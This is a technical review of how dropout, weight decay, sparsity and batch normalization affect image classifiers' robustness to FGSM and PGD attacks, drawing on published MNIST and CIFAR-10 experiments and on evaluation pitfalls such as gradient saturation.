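Dropout adds no term to the loss, but averaging over its randomness reveals a hidden penalty. The simplest case is linear regression with dropout on the inputs. Here training divides the inputs that survive by 1 − q, where q is the dropout rate, instead of shrinking the weights at test time. Each input then keeps its average value xⱼ, and its variance is

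xⱼ² · q/(1 − q)

For a target t, the squared error ½(t − w·x)² then has an average over the dropout noise of

½(t − w·x)² + ½ · q/(1 − q) · Σxⱼ²wⱼ²

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is an L2 penalty in which each squared weight is multiplied by the square of its input. The factor q/(1 − q) is 1 at q = 0.5 and 0.25 at q = 0.2.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended this to other models, including logistic regression. There the penalty on each image is approximately

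½ · q/(1 − q) · p(1 − p) · Σxⱼ²wⱼ²

where p is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and 0.02 when it is 98% confident. Confident predictions therefore make the penalty smaller, which is nearly the reverse of strong weight decay, whose benefit depends on keeping scores small. So even in a linear classifier, where dropout most resembles an L2 penalty, there is no reason to expect it to straighten a tilted boundary in the same way.

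The factor xⱼ² matters even more for FGSM. Dropout doesn't penalize a weight on images where its input is 0, so weights on rarely active inputs get a smaller penalty overall. Wager and colleagues showed that this can improve ordinary accuracy. They simulated a task with 50 useful inputs, each active only 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. On test examples where some of the useful inputs were active, dropout gave 73% accuracy and an L2 penalty gave 66%. The smaller penalty could be a weakness under attack, because FGSM can change a pixel in every image, including those where it is blank. If a pixel has ink in only 4% of images, its weight gets about 4% of the dropout penalty it would get if the pixel always had equally dark ink.

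### Pixels that are always blank

The extreme case is a pixel near the edge that is 0 in every training image. Dropout does not penalize its weight, because xⱼ² is always 0. The ordinary loss does not change the weight either, because the gradient for that weight is proportional to xⱼ, so it keeps its random initial value. An attacker can still raise the pixel from 0 to ε, which increases the loss whenever the weight has the right sign for the attack.

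Weight decay does act on such a weight, because it shrinks every weight regardless of the data. Suppose 100 pixels are always blank and their weights start at random with size 0.05, half of them positive. FGSM at ε = 0.1 can use about 50 of these weights against any given image, which lowers the margin by 0.25. If decay removes 0.05% of each weight per step, that loss falls to 0.002 after 10,000 steps. If decay removes only 0.001% per step, the loss is still 0.23 after the same training, so only fairly strong decay helps.

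The argument also covers dropout on hidden units. With or without dropout, a weight on an input that is always 0 never affects what the network computes on a training image, so the training images provide no information about it. The argument no longer applies if the researcher subtracts the average brightness of the whole dataset from every pixel, because a blank pixel is then not 0, and both the loss and input dropout act on its weight.

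This difference between dropout and weight decay is inferred from the formulas rather than measured, but theory supports part of it. In *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) considered linear classifiers whose data vary only within a subspace, a limited set of directions. For example, if some pixels never have ink, setting their weights to zero leaves clean accuracy unchanged and lowers ‖w‖₁ unless those weights were already zero, which can only help under FGSM. The 2023 theorem on two-layer networks and low-dimensional subspaces is consistent with this, since a large L2 penalty reduced the gradients perpendicular to the data.

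Neither result measures how much blank pixels contribute to the failures of networks trained with dropout. A researcher could test this directly with little compute by training one MNIST network with dropout and another with weight decay, then comparing each network's accuracy under FGSM before and after setting its weights on the always-blank pixels to zero. If the inference is right and the effect is large, the dropout network should gain more accuracy.

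### The noise that dropout protects against

Dropout training is robust to a specific kind of random noise. *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which a statistician picks the weights of a model such as logistic regression, and an opponent multiplies each input by independent random noise that averages 1. The opponent does the most damage with dropout noise, which deletes inputs at random and scales up the rest. A model trained with dropout has the lowest possible expected loss against this opponent, and its expected loss under any other noise the opponent may use is no higher than under dropout noise.

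The word "adversarial" in this result can mislead, because the noise is much weaker than FGSM. It multiplies each pixel's value, so blank pixels stay blank, and it is independent across pixels, so most of its effects cancel.

Consider an image with 100 fully inked pixels and 684 blank ones, and a linear classifier whose weights all have size 0.05, half positive and half negative in each group. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 shifts the score by about 0.5 in a typical draw. FGSM at ε = 0.1 can use only about half of the pixels, because the others would have to go below 0 or above 1, but it still shifts the score by 1.96, of which blank pixels account for 1.71.

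Blanchet and colleagues also prove a version for dropout on the hidden units of a network with one hidden layer. There the opponent multiplies the outputs of the hidden units, which is further from what an attacker does to pixels. They wanted to explain why dropout improves generalization, and they recommend a dropout rate proportional to one over the square root of the number of training examples. Lowering the rate as the training set grows makes sense for preventing overfitting, but a larger training set does not make an FGSM attacker weaker.

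### Small weights in networks with hidden layers

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1 also give the boundary with the largest L2 distance to the nearest image. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that small weights can instead make deeper networks less robust.

Their theorem covers two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no explicit penalty. Earlier theorems had shown that if such training fits the data perfectly, the relative sizes of the weights approach a solution of

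minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y·N(x) ≥ 1 for every training image

where θ lists all the network's weights and biases and N(x) is its output. The solution satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, though it may not be the best one. Plain training therefore has a built-in tendency towards small weights, of the kind that weight decay imposes openly. Vardi and colleagues showed that when the training images are nearly perpendicular to one another and not too numerous, every network satisfying those conditions is fragile, even though a robust network exists.

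For example, a training set might have 260 perpendicular images, 130 in each class, with 784 inputs of typical size 1. Vardi and colleagues' robust network has one hidden unit for each image, and that unit stays off for all the other training images. Changing the network's decision on any training image takes an L2 change of more than 7 to the image. But each of the 260 units needs its own bias and output weight, and the squares of all the weights and biases add up to about 521.

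Two hidden units can classify the same images. One responds equally to all 130 images of the first class and the other to all 130 of the second. Their squared weights add up to 2.3, so an L2 penalty is over 200 times smaller for this network than for the robust one. But an L2 change of 1.74 brings any training image to the boundary, because moving away from all the images of one class and towards all those of the other changes both units. Spread evenly over the inputs, this changes each one by 0.06. Sharing units between images keeps the weights small, but it also lets an attacker use a single direction against all the images.

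The theorem makes the same prediction in general. A single perturbation, with the appropriate sign, changes the network's decision on every training image. This perturbation is a scaled sum of the training images, with signs given by their labels. It depends only on the data, so it should transfer between networks of different widths.

MNIST is well outside the theorem's assumptions. With 784 inputs, the theorem covers at most about 260 images even if they are exactly perpendicular, and handwritten digits overlap heavily. Vardi and colleagues tested larger datasets and found that the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels, and that widening the network did not change the perturbation size needed. They also proved a version for arbitrarily large datasets, provided that only a limited number of images have exactly the minimum margin.

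Vardi and colleagues' theorem refutes the general claim that a network with smaller weights must be harder to fool. It is consistent with the finding that a large L2 penalty helps when data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. There the penalty removed sensitivity to directions outside that subspace, whereas the theorem's perturbation is a sum of training images and so lies within it. The theorem is also consistent with Tanay and Griffin's results on strong weight decay, because it applies to networks that fit every training image with the smallest weights possible, and a strong penalty can stop a network from fitting all of them.

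### Sparse and low-rank weights

If the total size of the weights is a poor guide to robustness, their arrangement might be a better one. Researchers have studied sparse weight matrices, which have mostly zeros, and low-rank ones, which respond to only a few independent combinations of their inputs. A sparse matrix need not have low rank; *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) gives the example of a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has full rank.

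Langenberg and colleagues measured sparsity as ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is 1 for a vector with a single nonzero weight and 28 for one spread evenly over 784 pixels. This ratio is more meaningful here than either norm alone because halving all the weights doesn't change it. They found that adversarial training made the first layer of an MNIST network both sparser and lower in rank. They then tried to produce the same structure without adversarial images, using an L1 penalty for sparsity and a nuclear-norm penalty for low rank. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

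The MNIST network had five hidden layers of 20 units each. At ε = 0.05, FGSM and two iterative attacks changed nearly all of the unpenalized network's correct answers. An L1 penalty on the first layer substantially reduced that share, and so did combining it with a nuclear-norm penalty. Clean accuracy was 95.1% without a penalty, 95.3% with the L1 penalty and 93.3% with the strongest combination. This is better evidence for L1 penalties than the 2014 experiment because it measures performance under attack. However, it can't show whether sparsity or low rank made the network more robust, because the L1 penalty alone also lowered the rank.

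On Fashion-MNIST, Langenberg and colleagues kept the L1 penalties fixed and strengthened the nuclear-norm penalty on the second layer of a convolutional network. Robustness improved with each increase, but clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.0%. The adversarially trained networks were still more robust and had a clean accuracy of 86.4%.

In 2025, Barsbey and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about low rank, arguing that concentrating a layer's weights in a few directions makes the network very sensitive to changes in those directions. If a layer has 400 equal singular values whose squares add up to 1, each is 0.05, and the layer multiplies the size of any input change by at most 0.05. If one singular value dominates instead, it is close to 1, and a change in that direction comes out about 20 times as large. Concentrating the weights in a few hidden units similarly makes the network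 more sensitive to L∞ attacks.

To test this, they trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units and a nuclear-norm penalty, resetting the layer's overall norm to a fixed value at every step. Accuracy under attack fell sharply as the penalty grew. They found the same pattern in larger networks on several datasets, including under FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, with a penalty that pushes whole units towards zero. The strongest penalty cut accuracy under attack from 38.3% to 11.1% and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 82.9%.

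Part of the conflict with the 2019 results disappears when we distinguish sparsity in individual weights from sparsity in whole units. Barsbey and colleagues found that an L1 penalty on individual weights offset the harm from concentrating the weights in a few units, which agrees with Langenberg and colleagues' L1 results and with the formula ε‖w‖₁. But the L1 penalty did not offset the harm from low rank, so the disagreement over the nuclear norm remains.

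The overall norm of the weights may explain the difference between the results. Langenberg and colleagues' penalties could shrink the weights as well as rearrange them, whereas Barsbey and colleagues held the norm fixed or otherwise tried to remove its influence. When Barsbey and colleagues used the ordinary penalty on whole units without controlling for the norm, weak penalties made the network slightly more robust and stronger ones made it less robust. If the nuclear-norm penalty behaves the same way, Langenberg and colleagues' 2019 gains could have come from smaller weights during training, despite the lower rank. The 2019 networks were also much smaller, and neither paper includes an experiment with both teams' penalties on the same network, with and without a fixed norm.

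*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) cites earlier work which found that averaging over dropout noise in networks with a single hidden layer leads to a nuclear-norm penalty. Dropout on hidden units may therefore also push a network towards low rank, which would make it more fragile if Barsbey and colleagues' mechanism dominates. This could be one reason dropout has helped some networks under FGSM and hurt others, but none of these papers measured both rank and robustness in networks trained with dropout.

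## At which perturbation sizes and training settings the gains appear

A test at a single ε can miss a real gain. In an invented example, a plain network classifies every clean test image correctly, and the smallest ε that makes it fail is spread evenly from 0 to 0.10 across the images. An L2 penalty lowers clean accuracy by 4 points, but for the images the network still classifies correctly, the smallest successful ε is spread evenly from 0 to 0.20. Accuracy under attack is then 1 − ε/0.10 for the plain network and 0.96 × (1 − ε/0.20) for the penalized one, until each reaches zero.

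| ε | Plain network | Penalized network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 48% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

The measured benefit of the penalty depends on the perturbation size. The penalty raises accuracy by 48 points at ε = 0.10 but gives no gain at ε = 0.25. It also lowers accuracy on clean images by four points. The two accuracy curves cross at about ε = 0.008, so the plain network is better only against very small perturbations.

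Averaging over ε, as Sardar and colleagues did in their dropout experiment, hides this pattern. Over the same seven values of ε, from 0 to 0.3, the plain network here would average 21% and the penalized one 34%. That 13-point difference is far from the differences at the individual values, which range from −4 to 48 points.

Regularization can also help against small perturbations but hurt against larger ones. In the small CIFAR-10 network of Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), which also had adversarial training, the L2 penalty helped at budgets below 16/255 and hurt above that. Their L2-penalized classifier of 3s and 7s had 59% error at ε = 0.25, but we can infer little from this about its error at 0.05.

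### Strong L2 penalties at a small budget

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested strong L2 penalties at a much smaller perturbation size in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. They rescaled the MNIST images to zero mean and unit variance and applied ε = 0.1 to the rescaled images. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on the usual 0-to-1 scale, so the perturbation size was probably about 0.03 on that scale.

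To test whether classifiers become more fragile as images get larger, they enlarged the digits from 28 pixels across to 56, 84 and 112. They attacked a linear classifier with FGSM. They also trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and attacked it with 100 steps of size 0.001 of the basic iterative method (BIM), a version of PGD that starts from the original image. The table shows some of the results, all on MNIST at ε = 0.1 on the rescaled pixels. The linear results for enlarged images were converted from ratios.

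| Network | Image width | λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28 | none | 92.4% | 53.9% |
| Linear | 56 | none | 92.5% | about 18% |
| Linear | 56 | 0.01 | 92.3% | about 53% |
| Linear | 112 | none | 91.7% | about 5% |
| Linear | 112 | 0.05 | 91.2% | about 54% |
| Two hidden layers | 28 | none | 98.0% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 56 | none | 98.2% | 53.2% |
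| Two hidden layers | 56 | 0.01 | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| Two hidden layers | 84 | none | 98.3% | 47.6% |
| Two hidden layers | 84 | 0.0225 | 97.0% | 87.9% |

In the network with hidden layers, the penalty raised accuracy under attack by 35 points at 56 pixels and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. At 84 pixels, it raised accuracy under attack by 40 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3. This is much firmer evidence for strong weight decay than Tanay and Griffin's LeNet comparison, which used ten attacked images and one training run per setting. Here the researchers measured test accuracy under a 100-step attack and repeated the training. They tuned λ on the linear classifier and reused that value for the network, so a value tuned on the network might do better.

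The results cover only one small ε. They also include no penalized network at the original 28 pixels, so part of the gain may come from undoing damage that the enlargement caused. This accounts for the whole gain in the linear classifier, where the penalty only brought accuracy back to about 54%. The network with hidden layers ended 21 points above its own 28-pixel result, so there the penalty did more than repair the damage.

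It is odd that enlarging the images does any damage, because going from 28 to 56 pixels a side only replaces each pixel with four identical copies and adds no information. A linear classifier could split each original weight equally among the four copies without changing any score or any loss of margin under FGSM. Training without a penalty evidently does not reach that solution.

Galloway and colleagues explain this by the scale of the loss, as Tanay and Griffin did for tilted boundaries. An image with more pixels has a larger norm, so weights of the same size produce larger scores, and the weight decay coefficient λ must be larger to compensate.

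The update rule suggests a second reason, related to the always-blank pixels of MNIST. The four copies always have the same value, so plain gradient descent changes their four weights by the same amount, and any initial differences between the weights last through training. These differences cancel on clean images, but FGSM can exploit them by changing each copy separately. Weight decay shrinks them. With a learning rate of 0.01, λ = 0.01 and the roughly 23,000 updates of the linear experiment, it would erase about 90% of each difference. It is unknown how much of the measured effect this explains.

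### Batch normalization

The same paper shows how much a penalty's usefulness depends on the rest of the network. Batch normalization takes each unit's input, subtracts its average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. The original advice was that users could then reduce other regularization without losing clean accuracy. Galloway and colleagues tested how this affects robustness by adding batch normalization to one hidden layer of their MNIST network.

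| Image width | λ | Batch normalization | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | none | No | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| 56 | none | Yes | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| 56 | 0.01 | No | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| 56 | 0.01 | Yes | 96.2% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 0.0225 | No | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| 84 | 0.0225 | Yes | 93.3% | 65.1% |

Replacing the penalty with batch normalization at 56 pixels raises clean accuracy by 0.6 points but lowers accuracy under attack from 87.9% to 8.6%, so clean test accuracy alone would not show the loss of robustness.

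Weight decay still raised the normalized network's accuracy under attack by 58 points, but with a worse tradeoff. Its effect should be weaker in a normalized network. If all the weights feeding a normalized unit halve, the standard deviation of its input halves too, and dividing by it cancels the change. An L2 penalty can therefore shrink those weights without reducing the network's scores. It keeps its usual effect only in layers that have no normalization after them, which normally include the last one.

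In a 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10 colour photographs, batch normalization lowered an eight-layer convolutional network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' 2015 comparison, in which batch normalization raised accuracy under the one-step sign attack by more than 25 points. The perturbation budgets were similar, at about 0.0075 of the pixel range in 2019 and 0.01 in 2015. The 2019 result deserves more weight because it comes from a stronger attack and repeated training runs, and because Galloway and colleagues found that batch normalization reduced robustness on several datasets.

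Dropout lowered accuracy under attack in Huang and colleagues' batch-normalized CIFAR-10 network and in Ke and colleagues' batch-normalized residual network on Fashion-MNIST. Batch normalization may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because dropout also did slightly worse on LeNet without batch normalization. The 2019 experiments did not include dropout.

Depth had a similarly large effect. Among the CIFAR-10 networks without batch normalization, accuracy under PGD was 55.6% with 8 layers and 40.3% with 13, although the deeper network was more accurate on clean images. Researchers who change the architecture along with the regularizer can easily wrongly attribute a difference of this size to the regularizer.

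### Choosing λ by clean accuracy

Most people choose the weight decay coefficient λ by accuracy on held-out clean images. In linear classifiers, at least, this leads to a penalty too weak for robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity trained logistic regression to separate 3s from 7s with L2 coefficients from 0 to 1. They measured each image's L2 distance to the decision boundary, without running an attack, and divided it by √n, where n is the number of pixels. The result is the smallest root-mean-square change per pixel that reaches the boundary, and FGSM cannot succeed with a smaller ε.

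The distance kept growing as the penalty increased, so the strongest setting gave the most robustness. Accuracy tended to fall, but only moderately, and it stayed above 94% in all the paper's plots for this task. The pattern was the same at image sizes from 10 by 10 to 36 by 36 pixels.

In the same plots, the normalized distance stays at or below about 0.1, which limits what an L2 penalty can do here. To flip an image, FGSM needs an ε somewhat larger than this distance, by a factor that depends on how uneven the classifier's weights are. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the factor is about 1.25, so an image at a distance of 0.1 would flip at ε = 0.125. More uneven weights would raise the required ε, but 0.25 is still a harsh test for this kind of classifier, and the penalty's benefit should be much easier to see at half that size.

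The conflict between distance and accuracy depends on the data. Megyeri and colleagues repeated the experiment on artificial data made of two bell-shaped clouds of points, which are easy to separate in many dimensions. Nearly every penalty strength gave both the best distance and the best accuracy. The problem instead arose with little or no penalty, when the loss became so flat that training stalled before finding the best boundary. The researchers attribute the difference to noisy examples, which can tilt the boundary when the penalty is weak and which the artificial data lacked.

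### When training stops

Megyeri and colleagues also found that distance improved much more slowly than accuracy during training and kept changing for many more updates after accuracy settled early on.

They offer a geometric reason. If a point's n coordinates are all 1 and a boundary through the origin has weights that are each +1 or −1 at random, the average L2 distance between them is about 0.8, however large n is. If every weight is +1, the distance is √n, or 28 for an MNIST-sized image. A random boundary is therefore much closer to any given point than the best boundary is. Training starts from random weights, and many boundaries between the random one and the best one classify well, so accuracy can be nearly perfect long before the distance is near its maximum.

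Training longer without a penalty does not necessarily improve robustness. On the 3s and 7s, the unpenalized classifier's distance peaked and then declined as its weights kept growing. Comparing the same pair of classifiers early and late in training could therefore give quite different estimates of the penalty's effect. Stopping training at a set accuracy, like the 96% in Sardar and colleagues' dropout experiment, may also leave too little time for the networks' robustness to settle.

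In networks with hidden layers, robustness can instead rise late in training. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humayun and colleagues found in 2024 that many networks become robust to PGD long after their training and test accuracy have levelled off. This delayed robustness, as Humayun and colleagues called it, appeared while the borders between the network's linear regions moved away from the data.

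Fahradyan and colleagues reproduced the effect on MNIST with AutoAttack at ε = 0.03, and on CIFAR-10 with larger networks. They trace it to a few hidden units whose outputs grow much larger than the rest and push each image's internal representation away from the points where other units switch on or off. In a small vision transformer, setting the four largest outputs to zero cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 39.8% to 21.9%, while zeroing four random outputs cut it only to 38.8%. Zeroing the four largest also reduced clean accuracy, from 71.9% to 59.4%.

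Regularization could plausibly delay or weaken the late gain by interfering with this process. Strong weight decay works against very large outputs, and dropout on hidden units would sometimes delete them during training.

Experiments in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* suggest the opposite for weight decay, since they linked stronger decay to an earlier fall in the density of region borders. The paper also argues informally that late in training, this density is at most proportional to log(1/λ), where λ is the weight decay strength. Raising λ a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001, lowers this limit by only 40%. Across the networks in the experiment, the limit accounted for about 70% of the variation in the final density.

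The density is an imperfect proxy for robustness. In some other runs in the paper, the average size of the network's input gradient rose late in training while the density fell. Testing whether stronger decay makes robustness appear earlier in training would require training the same network at several values of λ, well past the point where test accuracy levels off, and measuring accuracy under attack throughout.

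It is also unclear how often delayed robustness affects the usual MNIST comparisons. The clearest example in the local-complexity paper used only 1,000 training images and starting weights twice the normal size, and some of its runs lasted up to a million updates. Fahradyan and colleagues report that larger training sets make the transition happen sooner. A network trained on all 60,000 digits for 50 epochs might already have gone through it or be in the middle of it.

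### Weight decay and learning rate under black-box attacks

Weight decay can also have opposite effects on different attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying one training setting at a time. They tested the networks at ε = 8/255 with two attacks that do not use the target network's gradients. The transfer attack computed perturbations on ten substitute networks, and the query attack ran a random search guided by the target's output scores, with up to 500 queries per image.

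The table gives results for a single network. The first six rows vary weight decay with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, and the last two vary the learning rate with weight decay fixed at 0.0005.

| Weight decay | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 0.1 | 88% | 27% | 28% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 88% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 94% | 1% | 32% |
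| 0.0005 (default) | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 93% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Reducing weight decay below the default made the network considerably more robust to the transfer attack but lowered clean accuracy by about seven points. Zimmer and Karame argue that weaker regularization gives a network a less smooth loss, whose gradients align less with those of the substitutes. They trained the substitutes with default settings, so the target may have been more robust simply because its settings were different. An attacker who guessed the low weight decay and trained substitutes to match might do better, and one with access to the target's weights would not need substitutes.

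They also conclude that more weight decay improves robustness to query attacks, but their results for a single network hardly support this. All four series of experiments include the default settings, at which accuracy under the query attack was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. Accuracy did not vary much more than that across weight decays from 0.000001 to 0.002, ranging from 23% to 34%. The only clear change came with very strong decay, where accuracy under the query attack fell along with clean accuracy.

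The trend is clearer when three networks each train on a separate third of the data and average their logits. Raising weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under the query attack from 35% to 46%. Clean accuracy rose by almost as much, from 82% to 92%, which may explain much of the gain under attack.

The paper's headline gains, up to 64 points against transfer attacks and 28 against query attacks, come from changing the learning rate. But each update shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 also cuts the shrinkage per update by a factor of 100. At the original learning rate, a weight decay of 0.000005 would shrink the weights equally slowly. Zimmer and Karame tested values on either side of that, and the resulting networks had 87% to 89% clean accuracy, 18% to 41% under the transfer attack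 and 23% to 26% under the query attack. These results are close to the 89%, 31% and 20% for the lower learning rate, so some of the apparent effect of the learning rate may be due to weaker decay.

The learning rate must affect accuracy under the query attack directly, not only by changing how much weight decay shrinks the weights. At a learning rate of 0.0001, accuracy dropped to 13%, while reducing weight decay alone never brought it below 23%, even at values too small to shrink the weights appreciably.

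The choice of ε also limits these results. At ε = 8/255, the transfer attack fooled the network on practically every image for all weight decays between 0.0002 and 0.002. Most users would choose a value in that range, and any differences within it could only show up at a smaller ε.

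## Whether FGSM is a strong enough test

FGSM tests a single change to each image. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the network may be robust, or another change of the same size might have caused an error. Dropout and weight decay alter the gradients that FGSM uses to choose the change, so they can affect how well the attack works as well as how robust the network is.

### One long step and several short ones

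Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* that FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget for some two-class linear classifiers. The L2-penalized logistic regression for 3s and 7s is one of these, so no attack at the same ε could raise its error above 59%. Galloway and colleagues called that figure "fairly uninformative in isolation". Their criticism is reasonable because the figure covers only one ε and one kind of perturbation, not because FGSM is a weak attack on this classifier.

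A two-class ReLU network is also linear as long as no hidden unit switches on or off, so FGSM is still the best attack if the perturbation budget is too small to switch any unit. Larger perturbations switch units, which changes the slope.

Suppose an attacker can change only one pixel, by an amount r, and the wrong class leads the correct class by

−1 + 30r − 150r²

At r = 0 the wrong class's lead is −1, so the network is right. The slope there is positive, and FGSM with ε = 0.2 therefore raises the pixel by 0.2. But the lead peaks at 0.5 when r = 0.1 and returns to −1 when r = 0.2, so the network is still right and the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.02 produces leads of −0.46, −0.04 and 0.26, so it causes an error on the third step. FGSM with ε = 0.1 would also succeed. Accuracy under FGSM can therefore rise as ε grows, even though a larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one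 does.

With more than two classes, FGSM can fail even on a linear classifier. The loss gradient mixes the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose class A is correct, the attacker can change two pixels by r₁ and r₂, and the other classes have these leads over A:

B: −1.5 + 10r₁ + 10r₂

C: −1.4 − 11r₂

Raising both pixels by 0.1 would give B a lead of 0.5. But C is initially slightly more probable than B, so the gradient for the second pixel is negative and FGSM lowers that pixel. B's lead is then −1.5 and C's is −0.3, so the network still classifies the image correctly. PGD also misses this error if it starts from the original image, because every step makes C more probable. An attack that targets only B finds the error immediately.

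### How far FGSM and PGD differ on MNIST

Guo and colleagues attacked networks that separate 7s from 1s. They trained ten copies each of two ReLU networks, the fully connected LeNet-300-100 and the convolutional LeNet-5, without explicit regularization. The table shows average accuracy, with both attacks at ε = 0.1.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 99.57% | 34.91% | 7.84% |
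| LeNet-5 | 99.86% | 86.32% | 35.10% |

LeNet-5's accuracy under PGD is lower than a classifier would get by always answering "1", although FGSM alone would make it look quite robust. Since these networks have two classes and ReLU units, the gap between the two attacks must come from changes in the network's slope within the perturbation budget or from rounding errors in the gradient. The results for LeNet-5 were also less consistent under FGSM, with a spread between copies of 4.9 points, compared with 2.0 under PGD.

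Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi (2021) report a larger gap at ε = 0.3 in *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness*. Their network trained on FGSM images had 98.91% accuracy on FGSM test images and 32.55% on PGD images. They made the attack images with an undefended baseline network and reused them on the others, so these accuracies are for transferred attacks, not white-box ones.

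Their PGD-trained network had 99.02% accuracy on the PGD images but only 44.60% on the FGSM images. A network that withstood every perturbation within the budget would classify both sets correctly. Each network had apparently learned to recognize one kind of perturbation made against the baseline. A white-box PGD attack could well reduce the 32.55% further. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) cites Mądry and colleagues' finding that FGSM-trained networks can have no defence against PGD.

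### When a confident network has no usable gradient

FGSM can also fail because the network is very confident. Suppose a two-class network has a single sigmoid output, which turns the score s into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) of the first class, and the network gives an image of that class a score of s = 20.

1. The probability p is about 0.999999998.
2. The input gradient is (p − 1)∇ₓs. The factor p − 1, called the error signal, is about −2 × 10⁻⁹.
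3. Just below 1, the numbers that 32-bit arithmetic can represent are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The computer therefore stores p as exactly 1, and p − 1 comes out as 0.
4. Every entry of the gradient is then 0, and so is its sign. FGSM returns the original image, and the test counts it as an image that survived the attack.

In exact arithmetic, the tiny error signal would not affect FGSM, because FGSM discards the size of the gradient. The failure begins at a margin of about 17.3 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 8.3 in 16-bit arithmetic, and it affects only one of the two classes. For an image of the second class with a margin of 20, the error signal is p itself, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and 32-bit arithmetic can store far smaller numbers.

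A softmax output behaves differently because it has a separate probability for each class. The input gradient is the sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by a factor. For the correct class, the factor is its probability minus 1, and for each wrong class, it is that class's probability. At a margin of 20, the correct class's factor still rounds to 0, but the leading wrong class's factor does not. FGSM can then still step in a direction that raises the wrong logits, but this direction is worse because it doesn't take the correct logit into account. The whole gradient vanishes only when the wrong classes' probabilities become too small to store, at margins of around 100 in 32-bit arithmetic.

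An attacker can avoid this rounding by working from the logits. In the single-output network, the attacker can compute the error signal as −1/(1 + eˢ), which involves no subtraction and does not round to 0 at a margin of 20. The attacker can also ignore the probabilities and follow the gradient of the difference between the largest wrong logit and the correct one.

Researchers have mistaken saturation for robustness before. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) proposed defending networks by pushing their hidden units into the flat, saturated parts of their response curves. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a three-layer sigmoid network this way. It had 96.6% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary version. But for 97.9% of the images,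 the gradient was zero at every pixel, so FGSM had not changed them.

Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradient with less steep sigmoids and applied the resulting perturbations to the original network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. In a ReLU version, the softmax had saturated instead, and scaling down the last layer's outputs during the gradient calculation cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. The ordinary sigmoid network had no zero entries in its gradients, so training without a weight penalty does not necessarily make a network saturate.

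*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the 2016 paper that introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, traced the apparent success of another defense, defensive distillation, to the same cause. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, then removes the division, which makes the logits many times larger than usual. FGSM at first failed on these networks because nearly all the gradients rounded to zero.

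PGD takes more steps than FGSM, but it also cannot move an image with a zero gradient unless it starts from a random point where the gradient is not zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 100 steps of PGD on a defended CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. At ε = 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 79.12% with the ordinary loss and to 40.07% with a difference of logits.

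### What this does to comparisons between regularizers

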